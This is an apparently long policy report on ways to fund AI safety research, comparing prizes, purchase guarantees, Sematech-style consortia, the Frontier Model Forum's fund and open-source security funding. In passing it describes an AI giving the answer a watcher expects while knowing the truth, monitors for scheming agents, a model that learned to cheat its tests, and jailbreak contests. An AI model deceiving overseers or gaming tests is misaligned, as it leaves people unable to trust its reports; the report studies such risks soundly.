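| A way to make a model report what it knows | Its answers to questions that people can check | Give the answer a person would believe |
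| Proof that a future model is safe | Little, until someone builds the model | Choose a definition of "safe" that is easy to prove |

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered a prize for ways to meet the third of these targets, eliciting latent knowledge. This means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. In the centre's example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief has tampered with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The AI may know the diamond is gone but give the answer that a person watching the screen would expect.

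The centre offered $5,000 to $50,000 for promising proposals, without trying to specify a solution. Its researchers judged each proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, but the prize bought a lot of ideas for less than half the cost of an average Alignment Project grant. It was closer to a set of small grants for work already done than to a purchase guarantee.

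### What other safety prizes achieved

Prizes have done better when the funder wanted a product that experts could inspect. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a $250,000 competition for new ways to measure AI risks. In 2025 it gave three entries $50,000 each and five entries $20,000 each. Government institutes have used two of the top winners: Cybench, which measures how well AI can hack, and AgentDojo, which measures how easily hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. However, researchers already write papers like these for their careers, so the prize may mostly have rewarded work that would have existed without it.

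Anthropic tested a safeguard in 2025 by offering a prize to members of the public who could get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got it to answer all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total. The contest had a very clear criterion, and Anthropic could use the results immediately. A purchase guarantee for safeguards could include the same kind of test, with a prize large enough to attract the best attackers.

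Even a clear criterion can lose much of its meaning as models improve. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, hoping to find problems that would grow over time. It awarded 11 of its smallest prizes and none of the larger ones. When Google researchers tried the 11 winning tasks on a bigger model, performance improved again on six. Any guarantee that takes years to pay out faces this risk, which is one reason to spread the payments over several generations of models.

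None of these prizes was big enough to show whether a large guarantee would attract investment. A researcher can enter a $50,000 contest with a few weeks of spare time, but the prize is too small to justify raising $100 million.

### Proposals for AI

The nearest published proposal is in a British report, the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), which recommends spending £50 million on "pull mechanisms" for AI assurance technology, meaning tools that check whether AI systems are trustworthy. These would be prizes and milestone payments, which reward a team for reaching agreed stages, rather than a full purchase guarantee. The report also recommends giving £10 million of the AI Safety Institute's budget to young companies, so it combines push and pull funding as the American vaccine programme did.

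The same proposal, summarised in IAPS's *Assuring Growth*, calls for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards, agreed with the European Union and the United States. These standards could matter more than the £50 million. If the law required developers to check their models for hidden aims, a company with a good detector would have customers even without a purchase guarantee. The guarantee would then only need to cover the years before the law took effect, or the extra cost of a detector better than the law requires.

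A commenter on *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a group considering an AMC for "AI Safety" credits, but doesn't say what a credit would represent. That would have to be defined before anyone could buy a credit.

Whoever wrote the description would come under pressure from firms and politicians. Kremer and colleagues note that firms with a nearly finished product have the strongest reason to lobby, and will try to get descriptions that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. Politicians also prefer results that arrive while they are in office. Both pressures favour products that almost exist already, as happened with the pneumococcal vaccine. For alignment, that could mean a large reward for a detector some developer was about to publish anyway. The economists suggest offering several smaller commitments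 at once, some for near targets and some for distant ones, or having separate groups design rival schemes and compete for the money.

If developers paid for the guarantee, each would have a reason to leave the contributions to the others, since it would benefit from the research either way. A government or charity could pay alone, but researchers would have to believe that the money would still be there in five or ten years. In the pneumococcal scheme, donors signed binding agreements and the World Bank put their pledges on its own balance sheet, so manufacturers didn't have to rely on each government to keep budgeting the money. Researchers hoping for a second round of Alignment Project grants can apply elsewhere if it doesn't happen, but a team that had already spent $100 million working towards a guaranteed purchase would have no other buyer if the funder withdrew.

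## Could rival developers run a joint laboratory, as chipmakers did?

Grants and purchase guarantees both rely on funders outside the industry for most of the money. Rival companies can instead pool their own money in a research consortium, which carries out or commissions research and shares the results among them. In the earlier example, where a method costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each of five developers, a consortium could fund the method without public money. The best-known American example is Sematech, which 14 chipmakers formed in 1987, although the US government paid about half of its costs.

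### How Sematech worked

In 1985 Japan replaced the United States as the leading producer of semiconductors. The Defense Department didn't want to depend on foreign chips for its weapons, so it matched American chipmakers' contributions to their joint laboratory, Sematech, with up to $100 million a year. Sematech's members, which included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity.

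*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes the terms of membership in Sematech. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. These limits were hard on small companies, since a firm with sales of $50 million paid 2% while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members could leave after giving two years' notice. Sematech could not sell chips, and its members could still do any research they liked on their own.

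Of the 400 technical staff at Sematech's site in Austin, Texas, about 220 were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how these engineers brought their companies' best practices to Austin and took results home. Many companies sent their most talented people, partly to get full value for their dues. Some engineers also pushed their own companies' pet projects, so Sematech had to set up an investment council to keep contracts in line with its strategy.

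Sematech's founders planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mainly on building and running a factory where members could work out better ways to make chips. The plan changed in 1989, when an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. Sematech began paying those suppliers to develop better machines. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991.

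The rivals switched to working through suppliers because the suppliers were weak, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. The switch also let them reveal less about their manufacturing secrets to each other. Members did share some information about their processes, and in many cases found that they had been guarding similar trade secrets. AI developers might discover the same about their safety methods, but each would have to reveal its methods to find out.

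Sematech also let its members compare their factories' performance anonymously. Members submitted about 50 measures, and each got back a table in which it could recognise only its own figures. One company discovered that it paid the most in the group for electricity, and got its supplier to lower the price.

After the shift to suppliers, Sematech's research began to change from a club good into a public good. The benefits were harder to reserve for members because an equipment maker wants to sell a better machine to everyone. Sematech at first barred suppliers from selling machines developed with its help to non-members for a year. Suppliers and outside chipmakers objected strongly, and Sematech suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. Sematech also dropped a rule that had reserved its know-how for members for two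 years.

One industry analyst warned GAO that this would lead to free riding, since companies could get similar benefits without paying dues. The evidence for that is mixed. Most of the ten outside chipmakers GAO interviewed said they hadn't joined because they were too small to afford it, and they generally reported slight benefits at most. But three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had shifted from developing processes for advanced chips to giving cash to equipment companies. That cash included $75 million for GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, which closed anyway.

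### Less duplication or less research?

Irwin and Klenow tested how joining Sematech affected companies' research spending. Using accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American firms, including 6 of the 14 members, they compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales. They allowed for each firm's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before and conditions in the industry that year. Membership lowered the share by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. At 1.4 points, the six members were spending about $300 million a year less than they would have without Sematech, a reduction equal to 9% of all research spending in the sample.

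Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The "cut" is the difference between what members spent and what the comparison suggests they would have spent without Sematech. If Sematech pushed non-members into spending more, the method would count that as a cut by members.

Irwin and Klenow think the members saved money by not duplicating each other's work. They describe a member's useful research as:

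E = R + (1 + λ)θS

Here *R* is the company's own research and *S* is what all the members pay into the consortium. The government adds *λ* dollars for each dollar they pay in, and each dollar of consortium research can replace *θ* dollars of a member's own. With 14 equal members each paying 1% of sales, and the government matching them (*λ* = 1), a member can cut its own research by 28*θ*% of sales and know as much as before. Including its dues, its total spending falls by (28*θ* − 1)% of sales.

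To produce the estimated fall of 1.4%, *θ* has to be about 0.09. So a dollar spent at Sematech needed to replace only 9 cents of research at each of the 14 companies. But without the subsidy, dues of 1% of sales would have replaced research worth about 1.2% of sales, and the members would barely have gained.

Members may instead have simply done less research. A company might let its own laboratory shrink because it expects the consortium to do the work, or because a discovery is worth less when all its rivals get it too. Productivity figures could help to distinguish the two explanations, but they varied too much from year to year to show any effect of Sematech. Irwin and Klenow also surveyed all 14 past and current members. Of the five that replied, three said Sematech hadn't changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient.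 The replies favour the efficiency explanation, but they are weak evidence because they come from only five companies judging their own decisions.

The size of the cut is also in doubt. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. One estimate of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01, although the version that gives more weight to larger companies held up. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Adding 46 firms and five more years made the estimates even less certain, but Flamm and Wang still conclude that Sematech seems to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

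They also object to the idea that sharing must reduce research. In an invented example, two companies each need $60 million of groundwork before they can start a $40 million project that would earn $80 million. Neither will spend $100 million alone to earn $80 million. If they split the groundwork, each spends $70 million to earn $80 million, and total research spending rises from nothing to $140 million. A shared set of models with known faults might serve as the groundwork for AI developers, each of which could then build its own detector.

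A consortium can be worth its cost to members even if nobody can tell how it changed their research. In 1996, the economists Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated members' returns on a sample of Sematech projects finished by April 1993. According to Flamm and Wang, the companies had never kept consistent track of what they gained, so the economists had to ask them for estimates and counted the benefit as zero when a company wouldn't give one. The economists thought their figures probably understated members' returns, and they didn't estimate the return to anyone else.

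Better evidence came when the subsidy ended in 1996. The members kept Sematech going, and paid more than they had before.

### Research consortia in Japan

Sematech is a single case. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. For each one, officials at the patent office identified the types of patent closest to its goals. The economists then counted how many such patents the participants applied for before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those for similar companies that hadn't taken part.

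Participants did better, but only by about 5% in the strictest comparison, which used American patents because Japanese firms sought those mainly for their most promising ideas. *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), an earlier study by the same economists, found that companies that joined such projects often spent more on research, the opposite of the Sematech result.

Some kinds of consortium did much better than others, with the best results when the research was basic and when members worked on similar technologies, as measured by the overlap in their patents. Results were generally worse when members sold competing products, but this effect was weaker and disappeared in some tests. The size of the budget made little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that design matters more than money, though they acknowledge that they could measure spending only roughly.

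Competition can weaken rivals' incentive to fund a consortium, because savings they all share tend to be passed on to customers as lower prices. Flamm and Wang cite a 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan that found a similar pattern at Sematech. When Sematech announced technical progress, share prices rose strongly for members that made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, while those of specialist chipmakers such as Intel hardly moved.

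Frontier developers have very similar technology, which should help a joint laboratory, but they also compete for the same customers, so the case for one depends on what it researches. If it made chatbots cheaper to train, competition would probably pass most of the savings on to users, whereas each developer would keep the benefit of preventing an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry. Today's rivalries should also matter less for basic alignment research, because it is far from any product.

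Sematech did little basic research. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. A laboratory for alignment theory would look more like the most successful Japanese projects than like Sematech.

The Japanese projects also show how members can hold back. In many of these projects before 1990, the consortium owned the patents that came directly from the work, rather than the company whose staff did it. Participants' lead over other firms tended to stall during a project, then grow after it ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies saved their useful discoveries for later, though the companies may simply have needed time to build on what they had learned. An AI researcher on loan to a joint laboratory would be similarly tempted to save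 the best ideas for their employer.

### Depending on the government

Public money can persuade developers to fund a joint project they would otherwise reject. If the $100 million method is worth only $15 million to each of the five, and the government pays half the cost, as it did for Sematech, each developer pays $10 million and comes out $5 million ahead. Any one of them could still do better by staying out and letting the other four pay.

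A government that funds half of a joint laboratory can withdraw its money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $11 billion for semiconductor research, including a national research centre often compared to Sematech. Natcast, which ran the centre, lost its federal funding in 2025. Sematech survived the end of its subsidy because its members already paid half of the costs, had their own engineers working there and had announced two years earlier that they would manage without the money. An AI laboratory that relied on developers for at least half of its budget would be better protected, though more likely to study what developers want.

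### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, is the nearest thing AI developers have to Sematech. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum doesn't run a laboratory, and its main joint spending on research has been a fund that pays outside researchers. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes this as an initiative of more than $10 million, established in October 2023. The money came from the four founding companies and from charitable donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

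The fund has made two rounds of grants. For the first, in April 2024, it approached researchers directly and asked for new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would support only research on models that companies had already deployed. This ruled out work on unreleased models. Developers would learn the most from that work, but it would also involve their most sensitive information.

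In late 2024 the fund asked for second-round proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners, who shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is building monitors that try to catch an agent scheming without looking inside the model. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions might deter misbehaviour in groups of AI agents.

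The best-known result so far is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the nonprofit SecureBio. Its 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and microscope images, test whether a model could help someone fix an experiment that isn't working. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund also supported a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons by the company Nemesys Insights, and the set's release was awaiting a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

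Tests of whether a model could help with a biological attack are good candidates for joint funding. Every developer needs them, and few have many virologists on staff. If five companies each commissioned their own test, much of the work would overlap. Some overlap is useful, however, because a mistake in a shared test misleads everyone who relies on it.

The fund has since narrowed its plans. The Meridian Institute, which had managed it independently, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. Outside the fund, the Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio have financed a laboratory study that compares novices who have an AI model's help with novices who have only the internet.

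The AI Safety Fund is tiny for companies of this size. Four companies and several donors put $10 million into it, while OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project alone was worth three quarters as much, $7.5 million. Four firms paying Sematech's maximum dues would have contributed $60 million a year, at 1980s prices.

The Forum hasn't explained why the fund stayed small, but the comparison with Sematech suggests some reasons. A formula set how much each Sematech member owed, while nothing obliges the Forum's members to match one another's contributions, and no government doubles them. Sematech's members got early access to new machines, but a developer that gives nothing to the AI Safety Fund can use the Virology Capabilities Test just as easily as one that paid for it. The chipmakers also had a common rival in Japan, whereas the leading AI developers worry mostly about each other.

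A developer can also support outside research through its own programme, as Google DeepMind does, which lets it choose the topics and take the credit. Money may not have been the only limit on the fund, because it still had some left more than two years after it began. The fund took about a year to go from requesting proposals to announcing the second round of grants, and it had to change managers in between.

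### What antitrust law allows

Another reason developers often give for not working together more closely is that competition law might punish them. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

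Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to make joint research less risky, and extended it in 1993 to cover joint production. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out what it does for companies that sign a contract to do research together:

- Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason and can't condemn it automatically.
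- If the companies notify the government and later lose a case, they pay only the actual damages rather than the usual triple amount. A venture that caused $100 million of harm would owe $100 million instead of $300 million.
- If they win, they may be able to recover their legal costs.

The law covers theoretical work, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings. Felstead thinks it would probably protect developers that designed safety tests together or compared ways of measuring how robust their models are. It doesn't make them immune. The protection also depends on a contract, so an informal exchange between researchers at two companies might not count.

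The law does not cover agreements to divide a market or restrict what members sell. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the research reasonably requires them. A joint laboratory could therefore study how to detect a dangerous model, but its members would be in a much weaker legal position if they agreed to stop developing such models until they had a fix, because a court might see that as competitors agreeing to limit supply. A company runs little legal risk if it decides to pause without coordinating with others, or if it pauses because a law requires it.

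In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the companies left out unreleased models. That is possible, but they also had an obvious commercial reason, since access to an unreleased model would show a rival what is coming and roughly when.

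Reformers have several proposals. Felstead would amend the 1984 law to allow joint pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would let companies share information about the risks of frontier models without breaching antitrust law, modelled on a 2015 exemption for cybersecurity threats. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also replace the guidelines on working with competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. New guidelines would be quicker than a new law, but they wouldn't stop private companies from suing.

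Developers can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, through a procedure called a business review. Felstead acknowledges that most safety collaboration probably wouldn't break current law, and that the main problem is uncertainty. Antitrust law is therefore a plausible obstacle to joint pauses, but it doesn't explain well why developers spend so little on joint research. Paying a nonprofit to write virology questions, for example, doesn't require developers to exchange secrets, yet they have put only a few million dollars into such work.

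### What a joint laboratory could study

A joint laboratory would work best on problems that all developers share and can study without showing each other how they build their models. Alignment theory is the clearest case, because it is basic research and a proof about when an AI system will report honestly doesn't reveal anyone's training data. But most of the benefits of this research may go to the public and take years to arrive, so developers would probably need matching money from a government or charity.

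Tests for dangerous abilities would also suit a joint laboratory. The laboratory could keep the questions confidential and let each member run the test on its own unreleased models. Members could then compare scores as the chipmakers compared their factories. With only five members, though, they could fairly easily guess whose score was whose, so the laboratory might have to report only the average or the range. Developers would also share an interest in easy tests, which is a reason to have a separate standards body set the pass marks.

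For research on interpretability and on deliberately misaligned models, the laboratory could use models that anyone can download. Members would then try the resulting methods on their own systems. But a method that works on the laboratory's models might fail on more capable ones. The other members could learn from the failure only if the member who found it reported it, which is easier to agree to than handing over the model.

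Developers could also copy Sematech's later strategy and strengthen their common suppliers. The AI Safety Fund already does this on a small scale when it pays SecureBio or Apollo Research. The companies that sell training data and human feedback are suppliers too, and a joint project to help them catch careless or biased ratings would improve every developer's models. Developers that hadn't paid for the project might benefit too, as happened with chipmaking machines.

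Work on how to train a safe model is much harder to share. A developer's reward models, training data and methods for making a model follow instructions are part of what it sells, and an engineer who spends a year working on them alongside competitors can't forget what they saw. Filters that block dangerous requests are also hard to share, because developers have to keep the details from attackers as well as rivals.

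The laboratory could still help with some of this by working with one developer at a time. During the Sematech years, scientists from Sandia, a government laboratory, worked one-on-one with small equipment makers. An alignment laboratory could send its permanent staff to a developer's offices, under a confidentiality agreement, to find out why a particular model had learned to cheat on its tests. The staff could publish a general lesson only if the developer agreed that it revealed nothing confidential.

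## What does the funding of open-source security software teach?

Members of a joint laboratory pay before they see any results, whereas open-source programmers publish code that anyone can use, change and share without paying. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) cites an estimate that such code makes up 70–90% of a typical piece of software. Safety researchers share many of their tools in the same way, so the history of who has paid to keep open-source software secure suggests who might pay to maintain those tools.

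### Why popular software can have almost no budget

Suppose it costs $1 million a year to check a popular piece of open-source code for security flaws, and 10,000 companies would each gain $1,000 a year from the checks. (These figures are invented.) Together the companies would gain $10 million a year, but none will spend $1 million alone to gain $1,000. Organising 10,000 companies is also much harder than organising five.

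Companies pay programmers to write open-source code. Brian Behlendorf, who then ran the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that most open-source code has always served a commercial purpose. A company that needs a new feature has a programmer add it. But he saw a shortage of money for the preventive work that makes software more secure. AI developers spend in a similar way, since they readily fund safety research that improves their products.

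The best-known case is OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic between browsers and a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years. An attacker could send a server a short message but claim it was long, and the server would fill out its reply with data from its own memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

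Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote in a post that OpenSSL also sold support contracts and consulting but never took in more than $1 million in a year (reproduced in Yodaiken, 2014, *economics of free software*). Customers who bought these services were paying for work they needed themselves. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, calculated that the donations alone would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year to maintain more than half a million lines of code. The project had one full-time employee, and Marquess thought it needed about six, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*.

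The publicity brought in about $9,000 within days, mostly from individuals. Later that month the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Digital Trends lists 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. Five more joined in May, and Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) puts the new total at $5.4 million, which matches 18 pledges at the same rate.

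The first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit of its code, according to the Linux Foundation (2014). The initiative also supported OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, and the Network Time Protocol, which synchronises computers' clocks. Each company's yearly share was probably less than the cost of one senior engineer. Equal shares and a neutral organisation to hold the money made the agreement simple, but the companies reached it only after the flaw had exposed their own customers.

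### The $150 million plan

The Linux Foundation later moved this work into OpenSSF, which it set up in 2020. In late 2021 researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that Java programs use to record what they do. The flaw, called Log4Shell, meant that if an attacker got a program to record specially written text, such as a username, Log4j could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

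The White House called in technology companies, and in May 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a ten-point plan to spend more than $150 million over two years. Companies including Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged the first $30 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Much less than $150 million seems to have arrived. Behlendorf told TechTarget in early 2023 that the $30 million had been pledges rather than cash, and that the $150 million was what would be possible if companies pooled their resources. Aeva Black, who led open-source security at the US cybersecurity agency CISA for two years, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised".

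Nobody has published a full account of what the companies paid. Alpha-Omega, a grant programme linked to OpenSSF, provides a partial check. It raised $7.5 million in 2022, and by March 2026 it had given out just over $20 million in four years, about 13% of what the plan called for in two years. These figures exclude membership fees and the time of companies' own staff, so the real total is higher.

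The plan also lost people. Black said that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several companies moved developers from open-source security to AI, including most of the Microsoft experts Black had worked with. Microsoft did not dispute this but said it remained deeply involved, and Amazon said it was spending more than it had just after Log4Shell. The US government also reduced its support. Black said it was not following through on $11 million it had promised in 2024, and staff cuts and departures had nearly ended CISA's work in the area.

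The money that did arrive gave programmers a free way to sign their code so that others can detect tampering, and it made the sites that distribute most open-source packages more secure. But a free fix only helps users who install it, and nearly four years after Log4Shell, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of the flawed version.

### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker exploited a shortage of maintainers, the people who review changes to a project and publish new versions. Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer, was the only maintainer of XZ Utils, a tool for compressing files. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing code, while apparently fake users complained that Collin was updating the software too slowly. Collin handed over control in early 2023, and Tan spent the following year preparing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers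 that ran the software.

Schneier's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* describes how Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed a backdoor in a new version of XZ Utils weeks before it was due to reach two widely used kinds of Linux. Freund was working in his spare time, and no funder had paid for the check.

A salary might have made Collin harder to pressure, but the attacker was offering competent free help, which an overworked maintainer needs. A second paid maintainer would probably have helped more, since two people can check each other's work and vet newcomers.

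It is hard to show in general that money buys security. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) compared the funding of popular packages with their scores on an automated checklist of good security practice. It found a moderate correlation but rated the evidence as only moderately strong. Some of the correlation may exist because well-run projects attract donations more easily. The checklist also would not have detected a patient impostor.

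### What is open-source software worth?

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried in 2024 to work out the value of widely used open-source software. The Decoder's *Study* describes how they combined a census of the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites. They then made two estimates:

- Writing all of it once would cost $4.15 billion. They based this on a standard model of how much labour a program takes.
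- If every company had to write for itself each package it uses, the total cost would be $8.8 trillion, over 2,000 times as much.

About 3,000 programmers, or 5% of the total, produced 96% of the second figure.

The $8.8 trillion figure is a poor estimate of what the world would lose without free software. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, points out that few companies would rebuild everything themselves, because other firms would start selling replacements. The economists estimate the loss with such replacements in an appendix and get $177 million. That looks too low as a total, since it is less than the cost of writing the software once. The estimate depends heavily on what one assumes would happen without free software.

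Neither figure measures how much upkeep is worth paying for. Samuelson's condition depends on the value of one more dollar of checking, and a library can be worth billions while already getting enough checking. A funder can learn more from how concentrated the work is. Paying all 3,000 programmers $200,000 a year would cost $600 million, less than 0.02% of the $3.4 trillion that the world spent on software in 2020, and employers already pay some of them.

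If five frontier developers each built the same alignment research tool, together they would spend five times what one shared version costs, far below the ratio of 2,000 for open-source software. Avoiding duplication is therefore a weaker reason for sharing among developers than among ordinary software users, though universities, nonprofits and smaller companies would also use a free safety tool.

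### Funders that stayed

The German government started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and now runs it through the Sovereign Tech Agency. The fund pays maintainers for agreed work under contracts that start at €50,000 and last six months to two years. By late 2024 it had invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies, according to Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund*. Its budget has grown. heise online's *Budget 2025* reports that a parliamentary committee voted to provide almost €29 million for 2025, about 15% more than the cabinet had planned.

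Domenech Burin, who works at the agency, tested how the money affected four early recipients, including curl, a data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. The study compared the four projects' 12 repositories, which store their code and its history online, with 62 unfunded repositories of similar importance. It used a statistical model to estimate how activity in the unfunded group changed over time, match those patterns to each funded repository's activity before its contract began, and project what that activity would have been without the money.

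| Measure of activity | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | +144% | Yes |
| Proposed changes that maintainers accepted | +175% | Yes |
| New reports of problems and requests | +249% | Yes |
| Reports closed | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| New versions released | −48% | No, but only just |

The rise in changes to the code is some evidence against complete crowding out. The number of contributors barely increased, which suggests that the same people did more work. But the sample is small and the estimates are very uncertain. More changes are also close to what the contracts paid for, and none of the measures shows whether the software became more secure.

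Alpha-Omega relies on companies instead. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have funded it since 2022. In 2023 it made ten grants totaling over $2.8 million, according to Alpha-Omega (2024), and it also funded an audit of OpenSSL. Many of its grants pay for security staff at the foundations behind programming languages such as Python, where one person's work can protect thousands of packages.

Alpha-Omega depends on money from three companies, while thousands of others benefit without paying. This is close to Olson's privileged group, since each of the three runs so much open-source code that spending a few million dollars a year is worthwhile even if most users contribute nothing. With only three main donors, Alpha-Omega could also make decisions quickly. The OpenSSF plan needed far more money from many more companies, and most of them had less to gain.

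Government funding can be fragile too. The CVE programme gives every publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that security teams can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended it hours before the deadline. By then some of the programme's board members had announced a separate foundation to take over the programme.

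The scare seems to have led to more secure funding. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CVE used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget and now apparently has a protected place in it. The contract remains secret, even from the programme's board. The European Union has meanwhile launched its own system of identifiers, which provides a backup but could mean that security teams have to match two sets of identifiers.

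### AI companies start to pay

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million to open-source security through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns Google DeepMind, so the money came from five corporate groups, most of which compete to build the best AI models.

The companies had helped create the problem they were paying to solve. AI tools find flaws so quickly that maintainers can't keep up with the reports, many of which are worthless. Curl's lead developer has complained publicly about the time he spends rejecting useless AI-written submissions. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the core of Linux, says in the Linux Foundation (2026) announcement that grants alone won't solve this, though he expects OpenSSF to help maintainers sort the reports.

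Anthropic added more funding in April with Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, along with $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j.

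The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash. They cost Anthropic less than their face value if it has computing power to spare, and they introduce future customers to its product. Maintainers can use them to find flaws and draft fixes, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a fix is safe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. For many projects, a salary for another maintainer might have done more good than the credits.

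Unlike the funding after Heartbleed and Log4Shell, these contributions did not follow a single famous disaster. The companies could foresee the danger because they were building the models that caused it. This is mildly encouraging for alignment, where developers also tend to see new risks first.

Funding in advance will matter more if AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attacks, because nobody can hire and train a maintainer in a few days.

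### Who maintains shared safety tools?

AI safety researchers also depend on free software. Inspect, one of the main frameworks for running evaluations, sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, records what it does and scores the result. The UK AI Security Institute created it and develops it with the software group Meridian Labs, so British taxpayers pay for much of its upkeep. Other groups build tools on it, including Anthropic, whose Petri uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour.

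Interpretability researchers rely on shared code to read and change the numbers inside a model. Neel Nanda wrote one popular library, TransformerLens, and later handed it to other maintainers. Someone has to adapt it when a new family of models works differently from earlier ones. Another library, NNsight, belongs to a project at Northeastern University that received $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. Volunteers and nonprofits maintain many smaller tools.

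Governments, charities and volunteers support much of the upkeep of shared evaluation software, while developers contribute some code and staff time. That resembles open-source security before Heartbleed, although the leading tools have far better funding than OpenSSL had. Inspect's main risk is closer to CVE's, because if one government changed its priorities, every user could need a replacement. A bug in a shared framework could also make a dangerous model look safe to everyone who tests with it. An impostor is a real risk too, because evaluation software often has access to unreleased models.

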